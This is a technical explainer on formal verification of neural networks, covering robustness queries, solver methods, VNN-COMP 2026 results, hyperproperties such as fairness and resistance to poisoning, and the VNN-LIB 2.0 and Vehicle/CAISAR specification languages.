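# Neural network verification beyond local robustness: properties of inputs, outputs and training data

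## What a neural network verifier proves

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove mathematical statements about trained neural networks. Training and testing a network on examples doesn't establish what it will do on inputs that nobody tried. A verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a precisely stated property, and tries either to prove that the property holds for every input in a given region or to find an input that violates it. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, trace much of the interest in such proofs to a paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. That paper showed that even very accurate image classifiers change their answer when somebody alters the pixels by amounts too small to see. An autonomous car with this flaw may fail to recognise a pedestrian.

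### The standard query

Most of these networks are feed-forward. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) defines such a network as a function f from lists of n numbers to lists of m numbers, composed of layers that each take the previous layer's output as input. An affine layer maps x to Ax + b, where the numbers in A and b are the network's parameters, set by training. An activation layer then applies one fixed function to every coordinate, usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

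The ReLUs make f piecewise linear. Without them, the stack of affine layers would collapse into a single affine map. Once you fix which ReLUs are on (positive input) and which are off, the rest of the computation is linear, and most verification methods exploit this.

A specification is the precise statement of the property to be proved. For most verifiers it has two parts, a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output, and the question is whether

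for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

The standard query is whether Q(f(x)) is true for every input x for which P(x) is true, where f is the network and P and Q are usually systems of linear inequalities. In practice, the tools search for a counterexample, which is an x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. The property holds if no counterexample exists.

A network is locally robust at a given input if it gives the same answer for every input within a small distance of that one. This property fits the standard query easily. For an image c that the network correctly puts in class k, and a small number ε, P(x) is the condition that every pixel of x lies within ε of the same pixel in c, and Q(y) is the condition that the score y_k exceeds every other score. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, P describes a box in 784 dimensions and Q consists of nine inequalities,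 one for each rival digit. For networks that output quantities instead of classes, Cordeiro and colleagues define local robustness as ‖c − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(c) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ, where δ is a second small number. For an image classifier, this one-line property takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the shared file format for these queries, because the format (at least in its older version) needs separate statements for each pixel.

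### Answering the query

The most literal approach is to translate the whole question into constraints and hand them to a general-purpose solver. Affine layers are already linear equations. A ReLU, y = max(0, z), needs a case distinction. If z can range from l to u, with l below zero and u above it, one adds a variable a that may only be 0 or 1 and writes

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

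Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0. The result is a mixed-integer program, which commercial solvers have been able to handle for decades. Related tools, such as NeuralSAT from George Mason University, treat the on/off choices as a logic problem. Whenever a combination of choices leads to a contradiction, NeuralSAT records a rule that excludes other combinations that would fail for the same reason.

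The difficulty is the number of combinations, since a hundred undecided ReLUs allow 2^100 of them, about 10^30. There is probably no general shortcut, because the problem is NP-complete. A competition benchmark that Edoardo Manino built to test verifiers shows why. It encodes instances of 3-SAT, a textbook NP-complete problem, as networks. Each instance is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the task is to find true/false values that satisfy all of them at once. One way to encode the sample clause is as the unit ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃). On inputs of 0 and 1 it equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 otherwise, so the output y₁ = 1 − (sum of all clause units) reaches 1 exactly when every clause holds.

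Fractional inputs would break this construction, so each variable gets two more units, combined as ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). For x between 0 and 1, that difference is zero at the two ends and positive in between. The differences are summed into a second output y₂, which is required to satisfy y₂ ≤ 0. An input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0 now exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so any fast method for finding counterexamples in ReLU networks would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The construction needs only one hidden layer. The counterexample problem is also in NP, because a linear program can check a proposed on/off pattern.

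Typical queries can still be solvable, but practical tools avoid exact reasoning for as long as possible. They use bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, ranges that are certain to contain every value the network can take. These ranges may be wider than necessary, but if the output range satisfies Q, the property holds regardless of the exact values.

Let f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) for x in [0, 2]. The claim that f ≥ −0.5 is true, because f rises from 0 to 1 on [0, 1] and stays at 1 on [1, 2]. But the simplest kind of bound propagation, which uses intervals, can't prove it. ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2]. Since x − 1 lies in [−1, 1], ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 1]. The smallest difference these intervals allow is 0 − 1, so the method proves only that f ≥ −1. This bound is loose because the method bounds the two terms separately, which allows x = 0 in the first and x = 2 in the second.

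Branch and bound repairs this by splitting a query that loose bounds cannot settle into smaller cases and bounding each of them. Split the example at x = 1:

- On [0, 1], ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1] and ReLU(x − 1) is exactly 0, so f ≥ 0.
- On [1, 2], ReLU(x) lies in [1, 2] and ReLU(x − 1) lies in [0, 1], so again f ≥ 0.

The lower bound is above −0.5 on both halves, which proves the claim. The second ReLU switches on at x = 1, so in this example splitting the input there is equivalent to splitting the ReLU into its on and off cases. For real networks, the two methods differ a lot. Halving every pixel's range in a 784-pixel image gives 2^784 boxes, so tools generally split on ReLUs for image classifiers and split inputs only for networks with a handful of them.

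Better bounds also reduce the need to split. α,β-CROWN, the strongest verifier at present, bounds each ReLU with straight lines instead of intervals. For a ReLU whose input z ranges from l to u, the line u(z − l)/(u − l) never falls below ReLU(z). In the example, that line is x/2. Since x is never negative, ReLU(x) = x, so f ≥ x − x/2 = x/2 ≥ 0 without any splitting. The line below the ReLU can be αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. When computing an upper bound on f, α = 0 gives f ≤ 2, while α = 1 gives f ≤ 1, which is exact. The α in the tool's name refers to tuning these slopes by gradient ascent, and the β refers to a method for incorporating the on/off assumptions from branch and bound into the bounds.

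A method is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it can prove or disprove every property it is asked about. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete, as the failed interval proof shows. Adding branch and bound makes it complete for ReLU networks, because there are only finitely many on/off patterns and fixing one leaves a linear problem. The worst case still takes exponential time. By contrast, the tool SobolBox samples many inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and may report that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes such reports as "high-confidence but unsound".

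Even a sound method proves things about an idealised network that computes with real numbers, whereas computers round after every operation. Manino and colleagues illustrate the difference with the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases as x rises in exact arithmetic. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994. They report that in whole networks such discrepancies grow large enough to invalidate many of the proofs verifiers produce. Some tools account for rounding. For example, PyRAT, from the French research agency CEA, keeps its bounds valid under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor.

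### What the tools can do in 2026

The developers of these tools have competed every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). The organisers run every entry on cloud machines of equal cost. An instance is one network, one specification and one time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout scores zero. Related instances form a benchmark, and the organisers rescale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool receives 100. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition, which ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones (those that fewer than half of the participants had voted for). α,β-CROWN won, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT.

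The field grew to thirteen tools in July 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give these results for the regular track of 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances:

| Place | Tool | Score (maximum 2,400) | Instances solved | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
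| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The winner solved 93.8% of the instances. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University produced the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months by having an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, write it. A penalty in the last column can mean a false proof, but also a missing or invalid counterexample. Agate's developer blames his poor result partly on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. SuperSimple is a deliberately simple baseline that runs a standard attack to look for counterexamples,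 then tries bound propagation, and never branches. It still solved 46% of the instances, so nearly half of the regular track doesn't need more sophisticated methods.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the competition is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its instances and Vibecheck proved 16, though the instances range from changes to a single pixel up to changes to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN failed on 77 of 200 instances for two small vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. Transformers contain multiplications and other nonlinear steps that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The competition includes no proofs about language models. Its only text benchmark, safeNLP, uses a classifier of about 4,000 parameters that takes sentence embeddings as input, and the proof does not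 cover the model that computes the embeddings.

ACT returned "proved" on all 200 transformer instances. Nobody refuted these results, but that is weak evidence that they are correct, because the benchmark's designers had already removed the images for which a strong attack found a counterexample. The designers warn that the remaining set may not expose unsound tools. ACT also received penalties on two other benchmarks, so its transformer results deserve suspicion until someone confirms them.

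On the extended track, α,β-CROWN received full marks for all 245 instances. In a benchmark on adaptive cruise control, it proved 34 properties and refuted 16, while Vibecheck refuted 17 of the same 50. Vibecheck must therefore have refuted at least one property that α,β-CROWN proved. This disagreement stems from floating-point rounding, and neither tool lost points for it. Under the rules, a counterexample that breaks the output condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earns full points but does not count against a tool that proved the property.

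Ladner and colleagues describe 23 regular benchmarks. Going by these descriptions, eleven test robustness around a known example, two mix robustness with other properties, and ten test something else. Of those ten, three are artificial exercises for comparing or debugging verifiers, and seven test rules from an application. One of the seven requires a generated camera image to show an obstacle at the requested distance. Another requires predicted settings for a power grid to stay within the grid's physical limits. The eleven robustness benchmarks are just under half of the benchmarks but contain 2,227 of the 3,373 instances, or 66%.

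All seven benchmarks on which α,β-CROWN solved less than 95% of instances are robustness benchmarks. This is partly because several proposers removed the easy images beforehand. One of the seven, on which the tool solved 63%, deliberately includes instances that had already run for 1,000 seconds without an answer.

### Why robustness, and what is wrong with it

Local robustness dominates mostly because it is easy to specify. Nobody can write down a formula for "this picture contains a cat". Cordeiro and colleagues describe the problem in terms of the data manifold, meaning the inputs that a network will actually encounter in operation. A specification needs to cover only those inputs, but in most cases no mathematical definition of them exists. The common workaround is to approximate them by a union of small regions around the examples in a dataset. Any labelled example then yields a specification.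 The example gives the centre of the region, the label gives the required answer, and only ε is left to choose. A short script can turn 200 test images into 200 queries. The rules for an aircraft collision-avoidance network, by contrast, had to come from the engineers who designed the system.

The guarantee covers only small balls around inputs whose correct answer was already known. These regions are boxes when distance is measured pixel by pixel, but the literature calls them balls. For MNIST with pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.03, one ball fills at most 0.06^784 of the space of possible images, or roughly 10^−958. This figure exaggerates how little the guarantee covers, since nearly all of that space is static that no camera would record. But a newly written seven will still differ from every stored seven by more than 0.03 in some pixel, so the proofs don't cover it.

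A ball can also contain inputs whose true label differs from the centre's. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues studied how often this leads a verifier to report false positives. They assume an oracle, standing in for a human expert, that assigns each image a set of acceptable labels, since a sloppy digit may pass for either 0 or 6. A counterexample is a false positive if the network's label for it belongs to that set, because an expert would not consider that label an error.

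They approximated the oracle by having other classifiers vote on each image, nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs). They accepted any label with roughly 30% of the votes, then collected counterexamples from α,β-CROWN. Their headline false positive rates, 6.9% for MNIST and 1.95% for CIFAR-10, each come from one network and one ε. Across all the networks they tested, the pooled rates are 5.7% and 3.4%.

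The voting classifiers make mistakes too, so the researchers checked the counterexamples for those two networks by hand. On MNIST, 13 of the 48 counterexamples the classifiers had labelled false positives were real errors, and 44 of the 647 they had labelled real errors were false positives. The corrected total is 79 false positives out of 695, or 11.4%. (Afzal and colleagues report 12.86%, which doesn't match their counts.) The same check on CIFAR-10 gives 5.7%. Both percentages are approximate because they depend on the researchers' judgements of small, blurry images.

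Their remedy is to relax Q so that it accepts, throughout the ball, any label that the voting classifiers assign to the image at the centre. Over the three MNIST networks and two values of ε, the number of proved instances rose modestly, from 1,572 to 1,682, but the specification now depends on the outputs of nine other networks, which nobody has verified.

Most counterexamples in this study were genuine, so the criticism hardly makes local robustness useless. But a successful proof can also guarantee a mistake, a problem Afzal and colleagues did not try to measure. If a ball around a 0 contains an image that any person would read as a 6, and the verifier succeeds, the network provably answers 0 on that image.

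## Which properties the standard query cannot state

Choosing better balls and labels would prevent some of these mistakes. No choice of P and Q can express certain other requirements, because the standard query concerns one network with fixed weights and one input at a time.

Suppose a bank uses a network f to score loan applications and approves those that score above a threshold. An auditor might want a proof of any of the eleven properties below. The table groups them by what they quantify over, meaning the set of things for which each property must hold. D stands for the training data, A for the training procedure and w for the weights that A produced.

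| Quantifies over | Property | What must hold | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single inputs | Domain rule | P(x) implies Q(x, f(x)) | Nobody under 18 gets a loan |
| Pairs of inputs | Monotonicity | x₁ ≤ x₂ implies f(x₁) ≤ f(x₂) | A higher income never lowers the score, all else being equal |
| Pairs of inputs | Global robustness | x₁ close to x₂ implies f(x₁) close to f(x₂) | A typing error of one euro never moves the score much |
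| Pairs of inputs | Individual fairness | If x₁ and x₂ are alike in every relevant respect, f(x₁) is close to f(x₂) | Two applicants who differ only in sex get similar scores |
| Several networks | Equivalence | f(x) is close to g(x) for every x | A compressed copy of the network gives the same scores |
| A distribution of inputs | Group fairness | The probability of approval is the same in every group | Men and women get loans equally often |
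| A distribution of inputs | Absence of a backdoor | No trigger sends more than a stated share of inputs to an attacker's chosen answer | No phrase in the address field gets most applicants a loan |
| Possible training sets | Resistance to poisoning | Every data set an attacker could have made from D leads to the same answer on x | Fifty fake repayment records could not have changed this decision |
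| Possible training sets | Privacy of a training record | A produces nearly the same distribution of weights with the record as without it | The network doesn't reveal who the bank's past customers were |
| Possible training sets | Deletion of a record | w is what A would have produced without the record | A customer's data has no influence after the bank deletes it |
| Possible training sets | Origin of the weights | A, run on the declared D, produces w | The bank really used the data it showed the auditor |

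Only the domain rule is a property that a single run of a single finished network can violate.

The entries on rules, monotonicity, robustness and fairness follow *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), in which Seshia, Desai and colleagues surveyed the properties that researchers had stated or assumed up to then. The bank example expands one of theirs. They sort specifications by meaning into ten overlapping categories. Some are not in the table, such as rules about a whole machine over time (a self-driving car keeps a minimum distance from obstacles while it moves) and criteria for how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a network. Another category, semantic invariance, belongs with the pairs. For example, a network that detects cars should give the same answer after the car moves to another part of the picture. Invariance, robustness and individual fairness have almost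 the same formula and differ mainly in which inputs count as similar.

Counterfactual fairness, another version of fairness, requires the bank to make the same decision about an applicant in an imagined world where that person has, for example, a different sex. The applicant's job and income might also be different in that world, so editing one field of the application doesn't test this property. You need a causal model to predict those changes, and the guarantee depends on that model's accuracy.

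### Why single runs are not enough

Seshia and colleagues also classify properties by whether one run is enough to expose a violation. A trace is the record of one run, which for a feed-forward network is the pair (x, f(x)). A trace property is one you can express as a set S of allowed pairs, and the network has the property exactly when (x, f(x)) belongs to S for every x. The standard query has this form, where S contains every pair (x, y) for which P(x) is false or Q(y) is true. A hyperproperty is one for which no such S exists, so you have to compare runs to find a violation.

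Monotonicity is a hyperproperty. To prove this, suppose some set S of allowed input-output pairs captured exactly the non-decreasing functions of one number x between 0 and 1.

1. The constant function 0 is non-decreasing, so S must contain (x, 0) for every x.
2. The constant function 1 is also non-decreasing, so S must contain (x, 1) for every x.
3. Let g(x) be 1 for x below ½ and 0 from ½ onwards. Every pair (x, g(x)) is then in S.
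4. So S admits g, which steps down from 1 to 0. This contradicts the assumption.

The argument also holds for ReLU networks, whose raw output is continuous and so can't make a sudden step like g. Every constant function is non-decreasing, so S must contain (x, c) for every x and every number c. S therefore admits every function, including the decreasing function 1 − x, which a ReLU network can compute.

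Constant functions are also globally robust and individually fair, so the same argument shows that neither property is a trace property. The argument also applies to the version of local robustness for networks that output quantities, ‖f(c) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ. Verifiers can still handle this version because f is fixed when they start, so they can run the network once on c and use f(c) as a known value in Q. Global robustness has no single c, so verifiers can't compute f(c) in advance.

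A violation of any property in the pairs group consists of two runs. Seshia and colleagues call these two-safety properties and say that in theory they are "not much harder to verify or test" than ordinary ones. A verifier can treat two side-by-side copies of the network as one larger network, so it doesn't need a new kind of algorithm. But the amount of computation can still rise steeply, because a second copy squares the number of on/off combinations. The 10^30 combinations in the earlier example become 10^60.

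Equivalence is similar, because a single run of f and g, treated as one system with two outputs, can expose a disagreement. Cordeiro and colleagues nevertheless list global equivalence as a hyperproperty, because they use the word for guarantees that cover every input and not just those near the data manifold. That is a different distinction, since a domain rule may cover every possible input and still be a trace property.

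Group fairness is harder because no finite number of runs can refute it when the distribution of applicants is continuous. Any million exact applications have a combined probability of zero, so another network could agree with f on all of them and still approve men and women equally often overall. A million decisions may be strong statistical evidence that f is unfair, but they aren't the counterexample a verifier needs. The verifier has to measure the region of applications that f approves, weighted by how often applicants fall in it. This is why Seshia and colleagues describe fairness as a hyperproperty "of a probabilistic nature".

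### Why the weights are not enough

In *Trustworthy AI* (2021), the computer scientist Jeannette Wing proposed to verify a model together with its data. Logicians write M ⊨ P when a model M satisfies a property P. Wing writes the task for machine learning as

D, M ⊨ P.

Her D stands mainly for the process or distribution that generates the model's inputs. It lets you state group fairness, which is neither true nor false until someone specifies the population. To state the last four properties in the table, you instead need the training data from which A produced the weights.

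A very small example shows why no inspection of the weights can replace that data. Let the model be a single constant w, and fit it by least squares. For the data set {1, 3}, training minimises (1 − w)² + (3 − w)², and the answer is the mean, w = 2. For {2, 2}, the answer is also w = 2. The two trained models are identical, so any method that looks only at the model has to return the same verdict on both. But the correct answers to questions about the data differ:

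- Was 3 in the training data? It was in the first case but not in the second.
- What would w have been without the second record? It would have been 1 in the first case and 2 in the second.
- How far could an attacker have moved w by replacing one record with a number between 0 and 4? The range is 0.5 to 3.5 in the first case and 1 to 3 in the second.

The example rules out only a method that is right in every case. Real networks have millions of weights, which leave more room for traces of the data, and an investigator may often guess correctly. But different data sets can produce the same weights in a network of any size. Training usually minimises the average loss over the data, perhaps with an added term that depends only on w. Duplicating every record doesn't change this average. If gradient descent computes each step from the whole data set, it will therefore pass through exactly the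 same weights as before, given the same starting point and exact arithmetic, so nobody can tell from the result whether each customer appeared once or twice.

Verifying where the weights came from is also difficult. Many data sets lead to w = 2, so showing that one exists is easy and proves very little. The bank has to say which data it used before anyone can check the claim. A later section covers ways to prove such claims.

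An attacker may plant a backdoor through the training data, but whether a network has one depends only on what the trained network does when the trigger is present. In principle, the weights and a distribution of inputs are therefore enough to determine this.

Seshia and colleagues include a category for specifications on learning algorithms, which they say tend to be trace properties. Their example is work by Selsam and colleagues, who used a proof assistant to find errors in machine learning software. The system here is the training program, and each run takes in data and returns weights. You can judge from a single run whether the program computed the right gradient, so gradient correctness is a trace property. But resistance to poisoning compares the weights it returns for different data sets, which makes it a hyperproperty of the training program by Seshia and colleagues' own criterion.

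### The limits of VNN-LIB 1.0

VNN-LIB, the file format that verifiers share, has also added restrictions. A query in version 1.0 contains no reference to a specific network. The user supplies the network as a separate file in ONNX, a common format for trained networks. By convention, X0, X1 and so on in the query are that network's inputs, and Y0, Y1 and so on are its outputs. Cordeiro and colleagues criticise this arrangement on several grounds.

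The standard query cannot state properties that involve a second run or a second network, because its variables refer to one run of one network. The usual workaround is to merge the networks, or copies of the same network, into a single ONNX file before verification. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the merged file is not the one people deploy. They add that merging loses the information that two parts of the file are copies of each other, so the verifier can't reuse bounds from one for the other.

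Several benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe depend on such workarounds. In LinearizeNN, the output of an aircraft taxiing controller must stay within a margin of a linear function of the input. The condition Q therefore involves x as well as f(x), so the designers added a connection that copies the input into the output, followed by another linear layer. The power-grid benchmark needs sines and cosines, which the format lacks, so its designers built the checks on the grid's constraints into the network as extra layers. These workarounds move part of the specification into the network being verified. A mistake in the extra layers can make the proof worthless, and a reader who checks only the specification file won't see it.

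A 1.0 query can constrain only inputs and outputs, so you can't state, for instance, that a hidden unit's value stays below a limit whenever the input is normal.

**Version 1.0 cannot refer to a dataset.** Most specifications would naturally begin "for every image in this file", but in 1.0 you have to write out the numbers for each image. Datasets range from thousands to hundreds of millions of items, so in practice a separate script generates the queries. The link between the dataset and the specification exists only in that script.

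Nobody had defined the format's grammar or what a query means mathematically. According to Roy and colleagues, developers built tools that accept incompatible variants of the format. Without a definition, it is also hard to settle what version 1.0 contained. Ladner and colleagues list linear arithmetic among the things it lacked, while Roy and colleagues say that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as 1.0.

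ONNX has the same weakness. Convolution is the basic operation of most image networks, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the ONNX documentation describes it in one sentence, which says that the operator takes an input and a filter "and computes the output". A working group formed in 2024 to define part of ONNX precisely, but it had announced no release date when Roy and colleagues wrote. Until such definitions exist, nobody can prove that a verifier checks the property its user intended.

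A smaller complaint is that users have to negate a rule by hand, because a 1.0 query describes a counterexample. If they forget, the verifier will search for inputs that obey the rule and report any it finds as a violation.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

Roy and colleagues published the foundations of version 2.0 in May 2026. A query now starts with a version number, then declares one or more networks, then lists assertions about their variables. After the version line, a query about monotonicity for a network with one input and one output could look like this:

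```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  x1 real [1])
  (declare-output y1 real [1]))

(declare-network f2
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  x2 real [1])
  (declare-output y2 real [1]))

(assert (>= x1[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= x1[0] x2[0]))
(assert (<= x2[0] 20.0))
(assert (>  y1[0] y2[0]))
```

The `equal-to` line declares that f2 is the same model file as f. The assertions describe a violation, a pair of inputs between 0 and 20 where the larger input gets the smaller output. For the network f(x) = ReLU(1 − x), x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 satisfy all four, since the outputs are 1 and 0. For f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), the example from the previous section, no values satisfy them, and a verifier that establishes this has proved that f is monotone on this range.

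The type `real` explicitly allows the verifier to treat the network as a function on real numbers and ignore rounding. If you write `float32` instead, the query concerns 32-bit arithmetic. For a network that consists of one SoftSign unit, the two queries can have opposite answers, because the rounding error described earlier is a counterexample only in `float32`. Version 1.0 had no way to specify which query you meant.

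A related keyword, `isomorphic-to`, is for two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Both keywords indicate that the verifier may be able to transfer bounds from one network to the other. Roy and colleagues expect this to improve efficiency "drastically" but report no timings. Another declaration names an internal value, so assertions can constrain hidden units. A network may also have several inputs of different types, for example an image and a list of facts about it.

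Roy and colleagues give queries a formal meaning without waiting for a formal definition of ONNX. They define the meaning of a query relative to a "network theory", which lists everything that a model format must supply, including its number types and the mathematical function that each model computes. They also formalised the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that it is consistent. This makes the query language precise, but a `float32` query still has no complete formal meaning until somebody supplies the network theory for ONNX.

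In the 2026 competition, all 24 regular benchmarks came in both version 1.0 and the new version 2.0 of the format. Four of the six extended benchmarks came only in 2.0, with 50 instances each. But Ladner and colleagues report that tools fell back to the 1.0 files when they met constructs they didn't recognise, so a good result on the regular track doesn't show that a tool can handle 2.0. Roy and colleagues allow tools to support only part of the format. For example, a tool can report through a standard command that it accepts only queries about single networks.

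Two of the four benchmarks use variants of ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. Ladner and colleagues have not yet published descriptions of them, but the names "isomorphic" and "monotonic" suggest that the first compares two networks and the second compares two runs. On the isomorphic benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 46 properties and refuted four. PyRAT proved 40, Vibecheck 34 and CORA 28. On the monotonic benchmark, four tools refuted all 50 properties and CORA refuted 47. Eight of the thirteen tools solved nothing on either benchmark.

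The isomorphic results are better evidence than the monotonic ones that verifiers can prove relations between networks through the new format. The monotonic benchmark contains no true properties, so it tests only the search for counterexamples, which is usually easier than proving a property. The two benchmarks make up 100 of the competition's 3,618 instances. The organisers plan to move entirely to version 2.0 next year.

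### What version 2.0 still leaves out

Every 2.0 query is a question of whether, for the given networks, some assignment of values to the inputs makes all the assertions true. This form covers "there exists" statements directly and "for all" statements through a search for counterexamples, but it doesn't cover statements that need one inside the other.

The standard query cannot directly state that a network has a simple kind of backdoor, where a single trigger, added to any image in some region, makes the network answer "approve". For a finite list of images, you can work around this by declaring the network once for each image and asserting that every copy receives the same change, but a region with infinitely many images would need infinitely many copies. The query also cannot express probabilities, so you can't state the usual version of the property, in which the trigger has to work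 on 90% of inputs, or any version of group fairness.

The query language cannot describe training either. It takes networks as finished files and has no notation for "the weights that A would have produced from other data". The least-squares example has a workaround, because its trained weight, (d₁ + d₂)/2, is an affine layer with the data as its input. You could save that layer as a network and use a verifier to find how far w moves when one record changes. A real training run has far too many steps and records for today's verifiers to handle this way, and methods that bound the effect of poisoned data need approximations designed for training.

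Finally, version 2.0 still has no way to refer to a dataset. Properties that involve one are written in more expressive languages, and a compiler generates the low-level queries from them.

### Vehicle and CAISAR

Cordeiro and colleagues compare Vehicle and CAISAR, the two main languages of this kind. Their team includes developers of both, so the comparison isn't independent, but they report weaknesses in each.

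CAISAR's language derives from WhyML, a language for verifying ordinary programs, and adds types for vectors and other objects from linear algebra. An example specification of local robustness for handwritten digits reads a network from one file and a dataset from another, sets ε to 0.01, and passes all three to a reusable definition of robustness. CAISAR can translate one specification for many different verifiers and can handle several networks at once. Its main weakness is that its types can't include the dimensions of an input, so an image of the wrong size may not be detected until the program runs.

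Vehicle is a functional language whose types can include dimensions, so its type checker can catch mismatched sizes before verification begins. The same example declares an image as a 28-by-28 grid of numbers and the network as a function from images to ten scores. The images and the labels are two datasets that must have the same length n, which Vehicle infers from the files. The final property applies the definition of robustness to each image and its label, and returns one verdict for each of the n pairs. Vehicle can also export a proved property to Agda, where an engineer can use it in a proof about the larger system that contains the network. But it connects to far fewer verifiers than CAISAR and can't combine several of them on one problem.

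Both languages avoid specifications that run to thousands of lines, and both keep the link to the dataset visible. Vehicle also treats "for all" and "there exists" as basic parts of the language, so it can express properties that VNN-LIB cannot. But no verifier in the competition will accept the result unless the compiler can eliminate the nested quantifier.

The datasets in these examples supply only the centres of the balls and the correct labels. Nothing connects them to the weights, and neither language checks whether the network was trained on them. The bank could load its own customer records into a specification for a network that somebody else had trained on different people's records, and the specification would still be valid as long as the dimensions matched.

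## Richer rules about a single run

When engineers can define a dangerous situation in numbers, the condition P can describe all of it, not just a small ball around a known example. Q can then specify how the network must respond.

### The ACAS Xu rules

The best-known rules of this kind concern ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. The neural network version has five inputs:

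- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, as an angle in radians from the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading, measured the same way
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft in feet per second

The network scores five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system picks the one with the lowest score. The system has 45 such networks with 300 ReLUs each. It chooses which network to use based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

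In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues wrote ten rules for these networks to try out Reluplex, an early verifier. One of them covers an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft:

P: 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

Q: "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

An angle of 0.06 radians is about 3.4 degrees, and ψ = π ≈ 3.14 means the two aircraft are flying in exactly opposite directions. A counterexample is an encounter within these ranges where the score for "clear of conflict" is less than or equal to each of the other four scores. These conditions are all linear, so the rule fits the standard query. Katz and colleagues proved the rule for all 42 networks they tested it on.

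The proof covers every encounter of the stated kind, including those unlike any on record. But the rule is weak. The aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they are less than a second apart, and any turn in either direction satisfies Q.

*CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that ACAS Xu is easier to specify than most tasks because it has very few inputs, each with a stated meaning. The aircraft's sensors and radio links determine the intruder's position before the network runs. A network that reads camera images has to extract such information from pixels, which is why rules like these remain uncommon.

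### Non-linear rules

Even when the inputs have a clear meaning, linear inequalities may not be able to express the rule. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, studied a network that predicts how a pendulum with friction moves. The network takes the pendulum's position and angular velocity and predicts both a tenth of a second later. Friction removes energy, so the predicted state should never have more energy than the current one. With mass m, length l, height h, angular velocity ω and gravitational acceleration g, the energy is

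E = mgh + ½ml²ω²,

and the rule is E(next state) ≤ E(current state). The squares of the two angular velocities make this rule non-linear.

Their method replaces everything non-linear with a convex region that contains it. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, which allows a solver to find the true maximum of a linear quantity without getting stuck at a lower peak. The steps are:

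1. Use bound propagation to find a range for every unit and every output.
2. Replace each ReLU with the region between its straight-line bounds.
3. Replace each square a², where a lies between l and u, with a new variable s that satisfies a² ≤ s ≤ (l + u)a − lu. The right-hand side is the straight line that joins the two ends of the curve, so s = a² is always allowed.
4. Find the largest increase in energy that these constraints allow. If it isn't positive, the rule holds.

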